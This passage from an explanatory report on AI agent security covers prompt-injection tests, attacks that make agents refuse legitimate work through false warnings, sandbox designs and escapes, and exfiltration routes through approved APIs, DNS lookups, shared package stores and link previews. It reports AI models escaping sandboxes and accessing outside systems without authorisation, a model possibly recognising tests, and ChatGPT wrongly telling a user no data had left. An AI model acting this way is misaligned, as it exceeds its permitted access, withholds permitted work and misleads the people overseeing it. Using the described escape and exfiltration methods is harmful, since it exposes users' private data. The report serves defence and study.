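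The figures in the table come from one company's tests of its own models, so we can't use them to compare that company with OpenAI or Google. They are also grouped by the agent's task rather than by the type of input it read. A user with a recorded call and a PDF would want separate rates for audio, images and documents, since a low rate for coding is weak evidence about audio.

### When the attacker knows the defence

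New defences often look strongest in the papers that introduce them, because they are tested against attacks that predate them. *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using attacks that were designed with knowledge of each defence and revised repeatedly. The attacks came from computer search, reinforcement learning and human testers. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

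Given that result, the 94% for Syed and colleagues' cleaners and the 96% for CADV are best read as rates for the attacks in those tests. Someone who sets out to beat either defence would probably succeed more often. Adaptive attacks also vary widely in effort. A hundred attempts is roughly what a patient person might make, but an automated attacker can make many thousands.

Adaptive tests have since become more common. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) applied one to 14 models, isolating one variable at a time to help separate the effect of the model from the effect of the tools or wording around it.

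Results also depend on the choice of benchmark. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tests agents on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy, with attacks modelled on ones found in real use. PromptArmor describes it as the only known benchmark on which any attack has succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The company works in AI security and has an interest in showing that models remain vulnerable, but if its claim is correct, the model's zero attack success rates on other benchmarks partly reflect how easy those tests were.

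### False warnings that stop legitimate work

An agent can also fail by being too careful. In *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, Xiao (2026) studied attacks meant to make an agent do nothing, using 51 tasks that the agent ought to complete in about 21 simulated workplaces. Xiao left the official records unchanged but added an urgent notice to some text the agent would read, forbidding it to publish, send or submit the item. The notice included a statement that it was unverified and had been forwarded from an unauthenticated outside inbox.

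Each agent did the tasks with its ordinary prompt and again with a prompt to put caution first and stop at any sign of risk. The table shows the share of tasks that the agent completed without the false notice but failed with it.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt urging caution |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.6% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 41.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 86.3% |

A worried developer might well add something like the cautious prompt. Gemini completed 96% of the tasks under either prompt when there was no false notice, so a developer who tested only clean documents would have missed the problem. In one log, DeepSeek's model wrote that the file was marked "final" and "approved" in its own record, with no restrictions, but still treated the notice as authoritative.

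Wording also made a difference. In seven tasks, the document really was subject to a legal hold and the agent should have stopped. DeepSeek's model stopped every time when the hold was written as an emphatic warning, but never when the document gave the same facts in neutral language. The other two models showed the same tendency, but with only seven tasks the difference could be chance, and it did not appear consistently in a second set of tasks about publishing. If the effect is real, an agent may miss a true warning that is stated neutrally, yet obey a false one because it is emphatic.

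Xiao then labeled each record with how trustworthy its source was, and instructed the agents in the prompt to check any unverified warning against official records or the content itself. They were to stop only if something confirmed the risk. On 15 document tasks with false warnings, DeepSeek's model and Gemini completed every task, up from 27% and 13% under the cautious prompt. GPT-5.4 completed 73%, up from 33%.

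Much of that recovery only reversed the losses caused by the cautious prompt. With the ordinary prompt, the three models completed 80%, 67% and 100% of the same tasks. Compared with that, adding the labels and the checking rule helped DeepSeek's model complete three more tasks and GPT-5.4 one more, while Gemini completed no more. In the 16 publishing tasks, GPT-5.4 and Gemini did slightly worse with the labels than with the ordinary prompt. Leaving out the blanket instruction to be cautious may help as much as adding labels.

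An agent that learns to discount warnings might also ignore real ones. Xiao tested this on seven publishing tasks that involved private data. With the labels instead of the ordinary prompt, leaks fell from four to one for Gemini and from three to two for DeepSeek's model, but rose from two to three for GPT-5.4. The results are inconclusive because the numbers are small, most conditions had one run per task, and GPT-5.4 judged many of the results, including its own. All three models now have successors or close rivals that Xiao did not test.

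Forging a label helped the attacker little in the document tasks, because the agents could still compare the warning with the official record. When Xiao altered the official record as well, the agents stopped in at least 93% of cases, which was the right response to the altered record. The defence therefore depends on a record that the attacker cannot change. Xiao supplied accurate labels and such records for the experiment. A supplier's contract that arrives by email may have neither, so an agent that finds a notice in it forbidding anyone to summarise or forward it may have only the contract itself to judge by.

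## How is the workspace isolated from the machine and from other users?

Filters and training make an agent less likely to follow a hidden instruction, and isolation limits the damage if it follows one anyway. To prepare the minutes, the agent may write a short program that splits the recording or extracts the price table from the contract. Without a sandbox, that program could read anything the user can, including saved passwords. On a provider's server, it might reach another customer's files. A sandbox can block such access whether the cause is an attacker, a careless user or a mistake by the model.

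The main isolation technologies are older than AI agents and have mostly proved reliable. Anthropic found that the weak points in its products were usually the newer parts its engineers had built around these technologies.

### What each kind of sandbox separates

Every program depends on the kernel, the core of the operating system. To open a file, start another program or send data over the network, a program makes a system call, which is a request that the kernel carries out or refuses. The kernel controls the whole machine, so an attacker who exploits a flaw in it can usually get around every rule it enforces.

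A container is a group of programs with access to only part of the machine. The programs have their own files, list of running programs and network connection, but they make system calls to the same kernel as every other container on the machine. Linux has more than 300 system calls, and the code behind any of them may have a flaw.

A system-call filter reduces that exposure. With seccomp, the usual filter on Linux, a developer lists the calls that a program may make and the kernel refuses the rest. For example, a program that only decompresses audio doesn't need to open a network connection. The list has to include the calls needed for unusual but harmless files, or the program crashes on them, but a list that allows too many calls protects very little.

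gVisor, an open-source project from Google, puts a second kernel between the container and the machine. This second kernel is an ordinary program. It handles most of the container's system calls itself and makes only a limited set of calls to the real kernel. An attacker therefore has to break gVisor first, and then find a flaw in the real kernel that those few calls can reach. The extra layer slows down programs that make many system calls.

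An operating-system sandbox, such as Seatbelt on macOS or bubblewrap on Linux, restricts a program on the user's own computer without setting up a separate system. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that the limits also apply to any program that the restricted one starts. Otherwise an agent could escape them by writing and running a script.

A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system, and a program called a hypervisor separates it from the real computer. Code that takes over the virtual machine's kernel controls only the simulated computer. It can escape only through a flaw in the hypervisor or a connection someone left open, such as a shared folder. A microVM is a stripped-down virtual machine that starts quickly.

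| Technology | What it separates | What it still shares | What must hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | Files, running programs and network settings | The machine's kernel | The kernel has no flaw that the code inside can exploit |
| System-call filter | A program from the parts of the kernel it doesn't need | The calls on the list | The list is short and the filter is switched on |
| gVisor | A container from most of the real kernel | The hardware and a small part of the kernel | gVisor handles hostile calls safely |
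| Operating-system sandbox | A program from chosen folders and the network | The kernel and usually the user's account | The rules cover the right folders, and all the agent's tools run inside |
| Virtual machine | A whole operating system from the real one | The hardware and any shared folders | The hypervisor is sound, the disk image is genuine and the shared folders are narrow |

### Why opening the recording is itself a risk

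A compressed video contains numbers that describe its layout, such as the size of a frame or the length of the next block of sound. The decoder, the program that unpacks the file, uses these numbers to reserve memory and fill it. If a malformed file gives too small a size and the decoder doesn't check it, the decoder writes past the end of the reserved memory. A skilled attacker can use the overwritten data to make the decoder run the attacker's code. This happens before the model reads anything, so training the model can't prevent it.

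In February 2026, researchers disclosed such a weakness in vLLM, a popular open-source program for running language models on servers. MITRE's *vLLM leaks a heap address when PIL throws an error* (2026), the official record of CVE-2026-22778, describes two flaws that together could let an outsider run code on the server by sending it a link to a crafted video. First, when someone sent an invalid image, vLLM replied with an error message that included an address in the server's memory. Operating systems place a program's data at random addresses so that attackers have to guess, and this leak cut the number of guesses from about 4 billion to about eight. The second flaw was a memory error in the decoder that vLLM used for video.

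The attack needed no account or user action, and the flaw scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity. It affected versions from 0.8.3 until 0.14.1 fixed it. The day after the disclosure, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no known exploitation. A server that runs a model for many customers handles all their requests, so one customer's malicious video could have exposed the others' recordings and contracts.

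The second case involves an AI feature directly. Google's Messages app on Android transcribes incoming audio messages before the user opens them. Project Zero (2026), a Google team that looks for serious security flaws, found that this let anyone who could send a message reach a flawed Dolby decoder. People rarely send audio in Dolby's format, which is mostly used in films and television, but the phone would decode it anyway.

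After about three weeks of preparation, the team found the flaw in less than two days. Building the attack on the decoder took about eight person-weeks. The decoder already ran in a process with limited privileges, but on the Pixel 9 this process lacked the system-call filter that Android's standard code includes. Project Zero estimates that the filter would have added at least a month to the work. The team took control of the kernel through a second flaw, in a hardware driver that the decoder process could reach. Dolby learned of its flaw in June 2025, and Pixel owners got a fix in January 2026, 82 days after the flaw became public.

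Android and Apple devices had the same faulty decoder code, but the team could not exploit it on Macs or iPhones because the version there included an automatic check against writing outside the reserved memory.

For an agent that accepts recordings, a safer design starts a separate process to decode each file. This process can read only that file. It has no network access or credentials, can make only a few kinds of system calls, and has limits on time and memory. It returns the decoded frames and sound to the main program, which checks their size and format, and then the process ends. An attacker who takes over the decoder controls only the frames and sound from a file the attacker made. Those frames could still differ from what the user sees when playing the video, so they could carry an instruction that the user would never find.

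Project Zero also recommends removing rarely used decoders from automatic processing. An agent that writes meeting minutes could accept the few formats that meeting software produces and refuse the rest. Some users would then have to convert old recordings themselves, which they should also do in a sandbox.

### How Anthropic, OpenAI and Docker build the workspace

Anthropic's three main agent products began with different designs, chosen partly by how well their users could judge what the agent was doing.

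The Claude website runs code for a user in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. None of the code runs on the user's computer, so Anthropic mainly has to protect its own systems and keep customers isolated from one another. Most of the security work before launch was on ordinary matters such as network settings and authentication between internal services. The drawback is that the agent has no lasting workspace and can't open files on the user's computer.

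Claude Code works on a developer's own machine, where it needs the developer's files. Its operating-system sandbox lets commands read files but write only inside the workspace, and it blocks network connections by default. A command may therefore be able to read a password file elsewhere on the disk, and only the network block prevents it from sending the password out. The limit on writing protects the network block, because a program that can change system files could remove the restrictions on its own traffic.

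The built-in sandbox covers only the commands that Claude Code runs in a shell, a text interface for controlling a computer. According to Anthropic's guide to isolating the product, the agent's file tools, local connectors and hooks run directly on the machine. Hooks are commands that start automatically at set moments, such as when a session begins. To isolate all of these, a developer has to run the whole of Claude Code in a container, a virtual machine or a separate program called the sandbox runtime.

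The runtime blocks changes to some sensitive files by default. On Linux, it lists the files to protect only once, at launch, so sensitive files in a project the agent creates during the session are not on the list.

Claude Cowork is for office workers, who can't be expected to tell whether a line of shell code is dangerous. Its first version ran the whole agent in a virtual machine on the user's computer and kept the user's credentials outside it. If the virtual machine failed to start, the agent couldn't work at all. Anthropic then moved the agent's main program outside and kept only code execution inside. It also moved local connectors outside, partly because some had to work with other programs on the computer.

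In this local version, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, the agent opens files in the user's folders from outside the virtual machine, and ordinary permission checks in the application decide which folders it may use. Anthropic considers the loss of security minimal, since the code the agent writes still runs in the virtual machine. But the change matters for the supplier's contract because the hypervisor would not contain a mistake in those permission checks.

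Cowork sessions now run on Anthropic's servers by default, and local sessions remain only for existing desktop installations. Each cloud session gets its own sandbox, which shares nothing with other sessions and disappears when the session ends. If the agent needs a file from the user's computer, the desktop app fetches it from a folder the user has connected.

Docker, best known for its container software, offers a microVM that runs coding agents from several developers. The agent has full administrator rights inside it. Docker's *Isolation layers* explains that the hypervisor is the boundary, so the design doesn't depend on limiting the agent within the virtual machine. Each microVM also has its own copy of Docker's container software, because an agent that could control the copy on the real machine would effectively control the machine. One small opening is that a program in a local sandbox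 can put text on the user's clipboard, so Docker advises checking it before pasting.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, is similar in design to Claude Code. In 2025 OpenAI documented a sandbox for developers' machines that uses the operating system's restrictions to limit writing to the workspace and block network access by default. Codex's cloud tasks ran in containers on OpenAI's servers.

Isolation does not keep a recording from the company that runs the model. Anthropic notes that the files Claude Code reads go to the model's provider with or without a sandbox. A company that can't let a supplier's contract leave its network needs a model that runs on that network.

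### Which files the agent can read, change or delete

The narrowest workspace has only copies of the files needed for the task. If the agent damages its copy of the contract, the original is safe. Temporary storage also limits how long the copies last, though the limit varies by product. Docker keeps a sandbox's files through restarts until the user deletes the sandbox. Cowork's cloud sandbox disappears after each session, but Anthropic saves the session and its files to the user's account, so the recording may last much longer than the workspace.

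Many tasks need a folder on the user's own machine. Cowork can open the folder as read-only, writable, or writable without permission to delete. To draft the minutes, the agent could read the recording and the contract from a read-only folder and write its draft somewhere else. The no-delete mode suits a folder where the agent should add or edit files, but if it blocks only deletion, the agent could still overwrite a file with a blank page, so the user would still need a backup.

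Folder limits can fail because of symbolic links. A symbolic link is a small file that points to another location, and opening the link opens whatever is there. Suppose a shared folder called Minutes contains a link named "archive" that points to the user's password folder. If the software checks only the path as written, it allows the request because "Minutes/archive" is inside the approved folder. The operating system then follows the link, and the agent reads the passwords. To prevent this, the software has to check where the link leads before allowing the request. It also has to open the exact location it checked, because a program in the workspace could otherwise change the link after the check and before the file is opened.

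A hard link is more difficult to catch because it is a second name for the same file, with no path to follow. If a file in the workspace is a hard link to one outside, an agent with write access through Docker's direct mode can read and change the outside file. Docker's access rules don't prevent this, because they apply only to the path inside the workspace.

Docker offers a safer mode for code projects, in which the agent has read-only access to the original project folder and works on a private copy. The user then chooses which changes to bring back. The agent can still read everything in the original folder, including any passwords a developer has left there.

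Files that an agent has changed can also cause harm after it has finished. Code projects contain files that run automatically when a developer saves a version, builds the program or opens the project in an editor. An agent with write access can change these files from inside the sandbox, and the developer later runs them outside it. Some of these files don't appear in the usual list of changes. Docker recommends reviewing files from a sandbox before use, like a contribution from an unknown programmer. An office worker faces a similar risk with a spreadsheet that contains macros.

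### How researchers got around the boundary

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of Claude Code running or processing project files before the user had agreed to trust the folder. In the simplest case, an attacker put a settings file with a hook in a shared code project. When a developer downloaded the project to review it and started Claude Code, the program read the settings and ran the attacker's command before asking whether the developer trusted the folder. Anthropic changed Claude Code to wait for the user's answer before processing these settings.

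The sandbox technology worked as designed in these cases, but the command ran before the protection applied. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* reports that in July 2026 researchers also got out of the sandboxes of Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and the code editor Cursor without breaking them. In its view, the software around the agents trusted their actions too much.

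The same article describes SharedRoot, an escape from Cowork's local virtual machine on Macs. The security company Accomplish AI disclosed it on 23 July 2026. Its researchers connected one folder to a new session and sent the agent a short message. The agent then read and changed files all over the Mac without a permission prompt. It could reach everything the logged-in user could, including keys for cloud services.

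In the attack, the agent first used a flaw in the virtual machine's Linux kernel to get administrator rights inside the virtual machine. A virtual machine is supposed to contain even an administrator, but Cowork had connected the Mac's file system to it in writable form and relied on the Linux kernel to keep ordinary users away from that connection. Once the agent was an administrator, it used the connection. The hypervisor didn't fail, but protection of the Mac's files depended on the kernel inside the virtual machine, and virtual machines are designed on the assumption that an attacker may control that kernel.

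Linux developers had fixed the kernel flaw in mid-June, according to Techzine's *Claude Cowork escapes from virtual machine*. But updating macOS does not update a Linux kernel inside a virtual machine, so the virtual machine's supplier has to deliver the fix. Giving the virtual machine less access to the Mac would have helped even without the fix.

Accomplish AI estimates that about 500,000 Mac users who ran Cowork locally were exposed, which doesn't mean that anyone stole their files. Anthropic closed the report as "informative" and issued no specific fix. The next version ran in the cloud by default, which avoids this escape route. For people who still run Cowork locally, the researchers recommend limiting the shared file system and tightening the settings that let ordinary users gain extra rights inside the virtual machine.

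In the demonstration, the researchers gave the agent the message themselves. A real attacker would have to get the agent to run the escape code, for example by hiding an instruction in a contract. Recent models would usually ignore such an instruction, but the virtual machine is there to contain the agent when it follows it.

Anthropic gave a fuller answer to an earlier report of a different escape, which the security company Armadin sent it in March 2026. That escape affected Cowork on Windows and could also remove the limits on network traffic. SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026) reports that Anthropic replied four days later, saying this was not a security issue because the attacker must already be able to run code on the computer. That is a fair point about the user's files, since such an attacker can probably read them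 anyway.

That argument is less convincing if the attacker wants a place to hide code. Rapid7, a security company, lists another flaw that also works only if the attacker can already run code on the user's Mac. Some early versions of Cowork checked that the virtual machine's disk image was present and had the right version marker, but not whether anyone had altered its contents. The attacker could add code to the image, and it would run with access to the shared folders every time Cowork started the virtual machine.

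Many companies use endpoint detection software to watch each computer for suspicious activity, but it can't monitor what happens inside Cowork's virtual machine, because the isolation that contains Cowork also keeps outside software from looking in. Anthropic says the software can't monitor cloud sessions either, because they don't run on the customer's computers. Administrators can collect logs of what Cowork did, but for the local virtual machine, Anthropic's engineers accept that reading logs afterwards is not the same as live monitoring. An intruder who changed the disk image could have worked inside the virtual machine without being inspected by the customer's security software.

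### Harmful instructions that outlast the session

Deleting the workspace doesn't clear the agent's memory. A hidden instruction in the supplier's contract could lead the agent to remember a new bank account for all future invoices, and the agent might use that account when the user next asks for help with a payment. The attack only has to succeed once, and a filter that checks new files may never check the memory.

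Anthropic expects this problem to grow because agents are keeping more from one session to the next. Its engineers think classifiers that examine the saved material at the start of each session will have to become more common. They do not report how often such attacks succeed.

If a sandboxed session of Claude Code can write to the program's settings files, it can add a hook or loosen a permission rule. The change applies the next time the developer starts Claude Code, perhaps without a sandbox. Anthropic recommends blocking writes to these files and reviewing every writable folder after the agent has worked unattended.

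An instruction can also spread between sandboxes. Docker lets agents share a store of skills, which are saved instructions and scripts for particular jobs. If one sandbox can change the store, an agent there can alter a skill that another agent uses later, even if the second agent can only read the store. Deleting the first sandbox would not undo the change.

It would help to record which file each saved memory came from. When the user deletes the supplier's contract, the software could then show any memories based on it and offer to delete them as well.

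### Whether agents leave when they can

An agent may leave its sandbox without any attacker involved, because something outside would help it finish its task. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes how Anthropic tests for this. The test gives a model a routine task in a sandbox with a deliberate weakness and places something useful outside. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases. Once outside, they misbehaved far less often than earlier models did.

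Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports how often a model used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox, which is a narrower measure.

| Model | Scenarios in which it used outside credentials or files |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

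The rates for Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 are far below a fifth partly because a model can get outside without using anything it finds there. All three rates come from situations designed to tempt the model, so 3% is not an estimate of how often an agent would do this in ordinary tasks. But Mythos 5.2 said it suspected it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic acknowledges this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. Some of the improvement since Mythos 5 could come from the model recognising the test.

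O'Rahilly and Kaviani also tried simple measures to keep models inside the sandbox. They described the sandbox and its rules to the model, gave it a way to report weaknesses, and had another program check its actions before they ran. Measures like these reduced how often models reached outside by up to 96%. If a model would otherwise reach outside in a third of cases, a 96% reduction would leave about 1.3%. Describing the rules takes little effort and is worth doing, but it affects only the model's choices, not an attacker's code that has taken over a decoder.

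Models have also escaped sandboxes that nobody had deliberately weakened. During outside testing of Mythos 5.1, a partner saw the model exploit a sandbox flaw to read files beyond its environment. Anthropic rated the incident as low-severity. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes a more serious case, which OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026. Several OpenAI models used a previously unknown flaw to break out of an isolated test environment, then accessed the working systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

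Anthropic then searched its own records and eventually found four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the testers had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the environment connected, so the models didn't have to break anything to get online. A wider search of about 481 million records found no other case as serious.

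All four incidents happened during cybersecurity tests, without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released models, so they are weak evidence of how often an agent writing minutes would do the same. But the configuration mistake could happen anywhere. Project Zero found the same kind of problem on the Pixel 9, which lacked a filter found in Android's standard code. It recommends checking regularly, ideally before every release, that each protection works. A basic check for an agent's workspace is to run a harmless program inside it that tries to open an outside website and a file in another folder, and to confirm that both attempts fail.

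## How is data kept from leaving the workspace?

An attacker who hides an instruction in a file can steal data only if the agent has a way to send it out. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, uses "lethal trifecta" to describe a system that has access to private data, reads content from strangers, and can transmit data to an attacker. The request for meeting minutes involves all three, because the recording is private, the contract comes from another company, and the agent can send email. Removing any one of them prevents the theft. The agent needs both files to write the minutes, and Willison thinks the ability to send data out is by far the easiest of the three to restrict without making the system much less useful.

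Egress control limits which outside addresses and services the sandbox may contact, whatever the agent's reason for sending something. After its exercise with the stolen cloud credentials, Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment would have worked. Egress rules could have blocked the upload, and folder limits could have kept the credentials out of reach.

### Starting from no traffic at all

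The safest default is to block all outgoing traffic except what the task needs. Blocking only a list of forbidden addresses fails as soon as an attacker registers a new one. According to Anthropic, Claude Cowork sessions for its Enterprise customers start with no network access, and administrators decide which destinations to open.

An allowlist names the destinations an agent may contact, and it can also limit the kinds of request the agent may send. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) shows the settings screen for Codex, where a developer can list approved domains and choose which request methods the agent may use. A GET request asks a site for a page, while a POST request sends it data. Allowing only GET blocks ordinary uploads, but data can still leave in the full page address that a GET request sends to the site.

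A proxy, a program that all traffic must pass through, usually enforces the list. The agent must have no control over the proxy, or a hidden instruction could get the agent to switch it off first. In Cowork's cloud sessions, the proxy runs outside the sandbox, and code inside can't change its settings or bypass it. The sandbox also can't reach a customer's private network, Anthropic's internal systems, or the special addresses from which cloud servers fetch information about themselves, sometimes including credentials.

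The sandbox holds some credentials of its own, which it needs to work with Anthropic's servers. They are valid only for a single session and expire within hours, so a stolen one soon stops working.

### What an approved address permits

Cowork's first allowlist included the Anthropic address that programs use to reach Claude models, because Cowork can't work without it. In January 2026, two days after Cowork's release, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed that an attacker could steal files through this address, which the allowlist treated as safe. The researchers connected a folder of confidential property documents and uploaded a Word file containing a hidden instruction and a key to an attacker's Anthropic account. Cowork then used the key to upload a loan estimate containing partial social security numbers to that account, without asking for approval.

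That demonstration used Claude Haiku, a small model. In a second test, Opus 4.5, which resists injection better, sent out customer records in the same way. PromptArmor also says Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, had reported the weakness in the Claude website before Cowork existed, and that Anthropic had acknowledged but not fixed it.

Anthropic's engineers now think of each allowlist entry as granting every function that the address offers, whereas they had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. An agent allowed to contact Anthropic's servers could also upload files to any Anthropic account, including a stranger's. Similarly, if a developer approves a code-hosting site so that the agent can download a program, the agent may also be able to publish there. Before approving an address, it helps to check whether an outsider could open an account there and receive data from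 the agent.

Anthropic fixed the leak by checking whose credential each request carries. A proxy inside Cowork's virtual machine intercepts traffic to Anthropic's servers and passes only requests with the token issued to that session, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. The proxy also blocks request settings that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something from another address, since the servers could otherwise make a connection that the sandbox isn't allowed to make.

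Anthropic couldn't do this check on its servers, where an upload with the attacker's key looks like any other customer's upload. Only software in the virtual machine can match a request to its session. But code running there with administrator rights, which the agent had in the SharedRoot escape, might be able to tamper with a proxy in the same virtual machine.

Suppose the agent preparing the minutes runs in a sandbox whose allowlist contains only the provider's own address. Its code tries to make three requests:

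| Outgoing request | Judged by destination alone | Judged by destination and credential |
|---|---|---|
| Upload the call's audio to the provider for transcription, using the session's own token | Allowed | Allowed |
| Upload the contract to the provider, using a key hidden in the contract | Allowed | Refused |
| Upload the contract to an unknown website | Refused | Refused |

The first two requests go to the same address, so a rule based on destination can't separate them. The second check is harder to build because most web traffic is encrypted. An ordinary proxy can see which site a request goes to but not which key it carries. To read the key, the proxy has to decrypt the request and encrypt it again, so anyone who takes over the proxy can read everything that passes through it.

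Neither check would prevent the agent from emailing the minutes to a list that includes the supplier. In Cowork's cloud sessions, connector credentials never enter the sandbox. Anthropic's servers contact the mail service instead, so the email doesn't go through the sandbox's proxy. Even if it did, the request would go to the user's own mail provider and use the user's own credential. Preventing this mistake requires limiting what the agent may do inside the mail service.

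### Name lookups and shared services

Before a program can contact a website, it has to look up the site's numerical address. It sends the site's name to a domain name system (DNS) server, which may forward the query until it reaches a server run by the owner of the name. The owner can therefore see lookups of names under its domain. Those names can contain data, so a lookup can carry information out of the workspace even if the program never connects to the site.

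OpenAI had blocked direct internet connections from the environment where ChatGPT runs code, and assumed that this kept data from leaving. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) reports that domain name lookups still worked and could carry data out and commands back in. In a demonstration, a user uploaded laboratory results to a custom version of ChatGPT that acted as a doctor, and the patient's name and the model's assessment reached the researchers' server. OpenAI had already identified the underlying problem itself and completed the fix on 20 February 2026.

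During the demonstration, the user asked whether the data had gone anywhere, and ChatGPT confidently answered that it hadn't. The model assumed that data couldn't leave the environment, so it didn't resist the transfer or ask for approval. Users worried about a leak shouldn't rely on the agent's own account of what it sent. A traffic log kept outside the sandbox is better evidence, if it also covers domain name lookups.

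A channel like this is too slow for a 40-minute video, but Check Point Research points out that the attacker can have the model pick out the most valuable part and send only that. From the recorded call, it might be the highest price the team is willing to pay, which is a few digits long. A limit on the amount of outgoing data would catch bulk copying but miss a leak this small.

To stop data from leaving through name lookups, developers can let the sandbox look up only names on the allowlist and refuse other lookups without passing them on. Alternatively, they can block all name lookups from the sandbox and have the proxy do them after it approves the destination. The second design requires less configuration, but some programs fail if they can't do their own lookups.

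The third leak went through a service inside OpenAI's network. ChatGPT's code sometimes needs extra software packages, and OpenAI supplied them from an internal store so that the containers didn't need internet access. Any container could attach notes to items in the store and read notes left by others, so containers belonging to different accounts could communicate, which OpenAI had assumed was impossible. Check Point disclosed the flaw in September 2026 (TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* describes the method in general terms). In the demonstration, a victim's session answered an ordinary question while fetching email from the connected Gmail account and leaving it for the attacker's session to collect. OpenAI has since shut down the store.

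The attack had to begin with a planted instruction. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026) lists three ways to deliver it: a prompt that the victim pastes in, a shared conversation, or a custom version of ChatGPT. What the attacker could get depended on which services the victim had connected. If the victim had connected none, the attacker could get only the content of the conversation, which could include an uploaded contract.

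Anthropic's lesson about approved addresses also applies here. OpenAI's containers needed permission to download packages, but the package store also let them write to it. A read-only store, or a separate one for each account, would have removed this channel.

A package store that can itself reach the internet is another risk. Fortune (2026) reports that the OpenAI models that broke out of a test environment in July got online through Artifactory, JFrog's package store. The models exploited an unknown flaw in the software. Check Point also examined an Artifactory installation, but its attack used one of the software's ordinary features.

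### Links and images in the agent's reply

Data can also leave through the user's browser, which the sandbox's proxy doesn't control. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safse when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that opening a link sends its full address to the website, which commonly records it. An attacker can therefore try to get the model to produce a link containing private data. If the address belongs to an image, the browser may load it without a click.

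Chat programs add another route because many of them preview links. To build the preview, the program contacts the website as soon as the message appears. PromptArmor found this happening with agents used through apps such as Slack and Telegram. The minutes could leak data in the same way if they contained an image whose address included the contract price. Any colleague's mail program that loaded the image would send the price to the attacker.

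OpenAI gives two reasons why it isn't enough to let an agent load links only from well-known sites. Many legitimate sites redirect visitors, so a link to a trusted site can lead to an attacker's. A strict list also produces frequent warnings about harmless links, and people learn to click through the warnings.

OpenAI checks the exact address instead. A separate crawler, which has no access to users' conversations, records the addresses it finds on the public web. An address in that index existed independently of the conversation and is much less likely to contain the user's private data, so the agent may load it automatically. If an address isn't in the index, ChatGPT tells the agent to try another site or warns the user that the link may include information from the conversation. OpenAI calls this Safe Url and also applies it when its Atlas browser opens pages and its Deep Research tool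 searches the web.

The supplier's public price page would pass this check, but the same address with the team's negotiated discount added to the end would fail, even though it is on the same site. A harmless private link, such as one to a new document in the team's shared folder, would probably also fail because no public crawler has seen it.

*OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on Rehberger's security blog Embrace The Red, describes two remaining gaps. First, an attacker can still get a little information from which public pages the agent opens. Preventing the agent from opening the same address repeatedly in a session would make this harder. Second, every team at OpenAI has to remember to use the check in the features it builds. OpenAI adds that the check covers only leaks through the address, so a public page that passes can still contain false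 information or a hidden instruction.

### OpenAI's Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode is an optional ChatGPT setting that combines many of these restrictions. OpenAI introduced it for organisations in February 2026 and extended it to personal accounts in June. OpenAI designed it for a small group of people, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and says most users don't need it.

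The help page, OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, lists what the setting changes:

| Turned off or limited | Left on |
|---|---|
| Live web browsing, replaced by saved copies of pages | Uploading files and having ChatGPT analyse them |
| Images from the web, and many images in ordinary replies | Uploading and generating images |
| Deep Research | Memory |
| Agent mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks on websites | Sharing a conversation |
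| Network access for code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace | Network access in Codex |
| Downloading files from the web for analysis | Existing choices about using conversations to train models |

When ChatGPT reads a saved copy of a web page from OpenAI's own store, it sends no request to the live site, so the site's owner cannot record any data contained in the web address. The copies may be out of date, and some pages will be missing.

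How Lockdown Mode handles connected apps depends on the type of account. On personal accounts and self-managed small-business accounts, it blocks apps from accessing live data in outside services or making changes there when doing so would conflict with its protections. In larger managed workspaces, administrators choose which apps and actions to leave on, and OpenAI advises them to consider who could see the result of each action. Reading from a trusted app can expose private data to the conversation but leaves nothing for an outsider to find, whereas a comment the agent writes in a document shared with a supplier discloses its contents to that supplier.

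Lockdown Mode doesn't prevent prompt injection. OpenAI says that an instruction in an uploaded file can still affect ChatGPT's behaviour and make it answer incorrectly. An invisible payment term in the supplier's contract could still end up in the minutes, and the fraudulent invoice emails that Barracuda found would still work.

Willison approves of the design because it uses fixed rules to block requests, so no AI model has to judge whether they are suspicious. But he also infers from the setting's existence that ordinary ChatGPT lacks robust protection against a determined attacker. OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels* similarly explains that the company marks some network features, including internet access in Codex, because the industry's safeguards don't yet fully address their risks. OpenAI offers these features outside its standard warranties.

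If a fixed rule blocks a route, an attacker gains nothing by trying it 100 times, whereas repeated attempts can eventually get past a model that resists 99.9% of attacks. But a route the rules don't cover can work every time until somebody finds and closes it.

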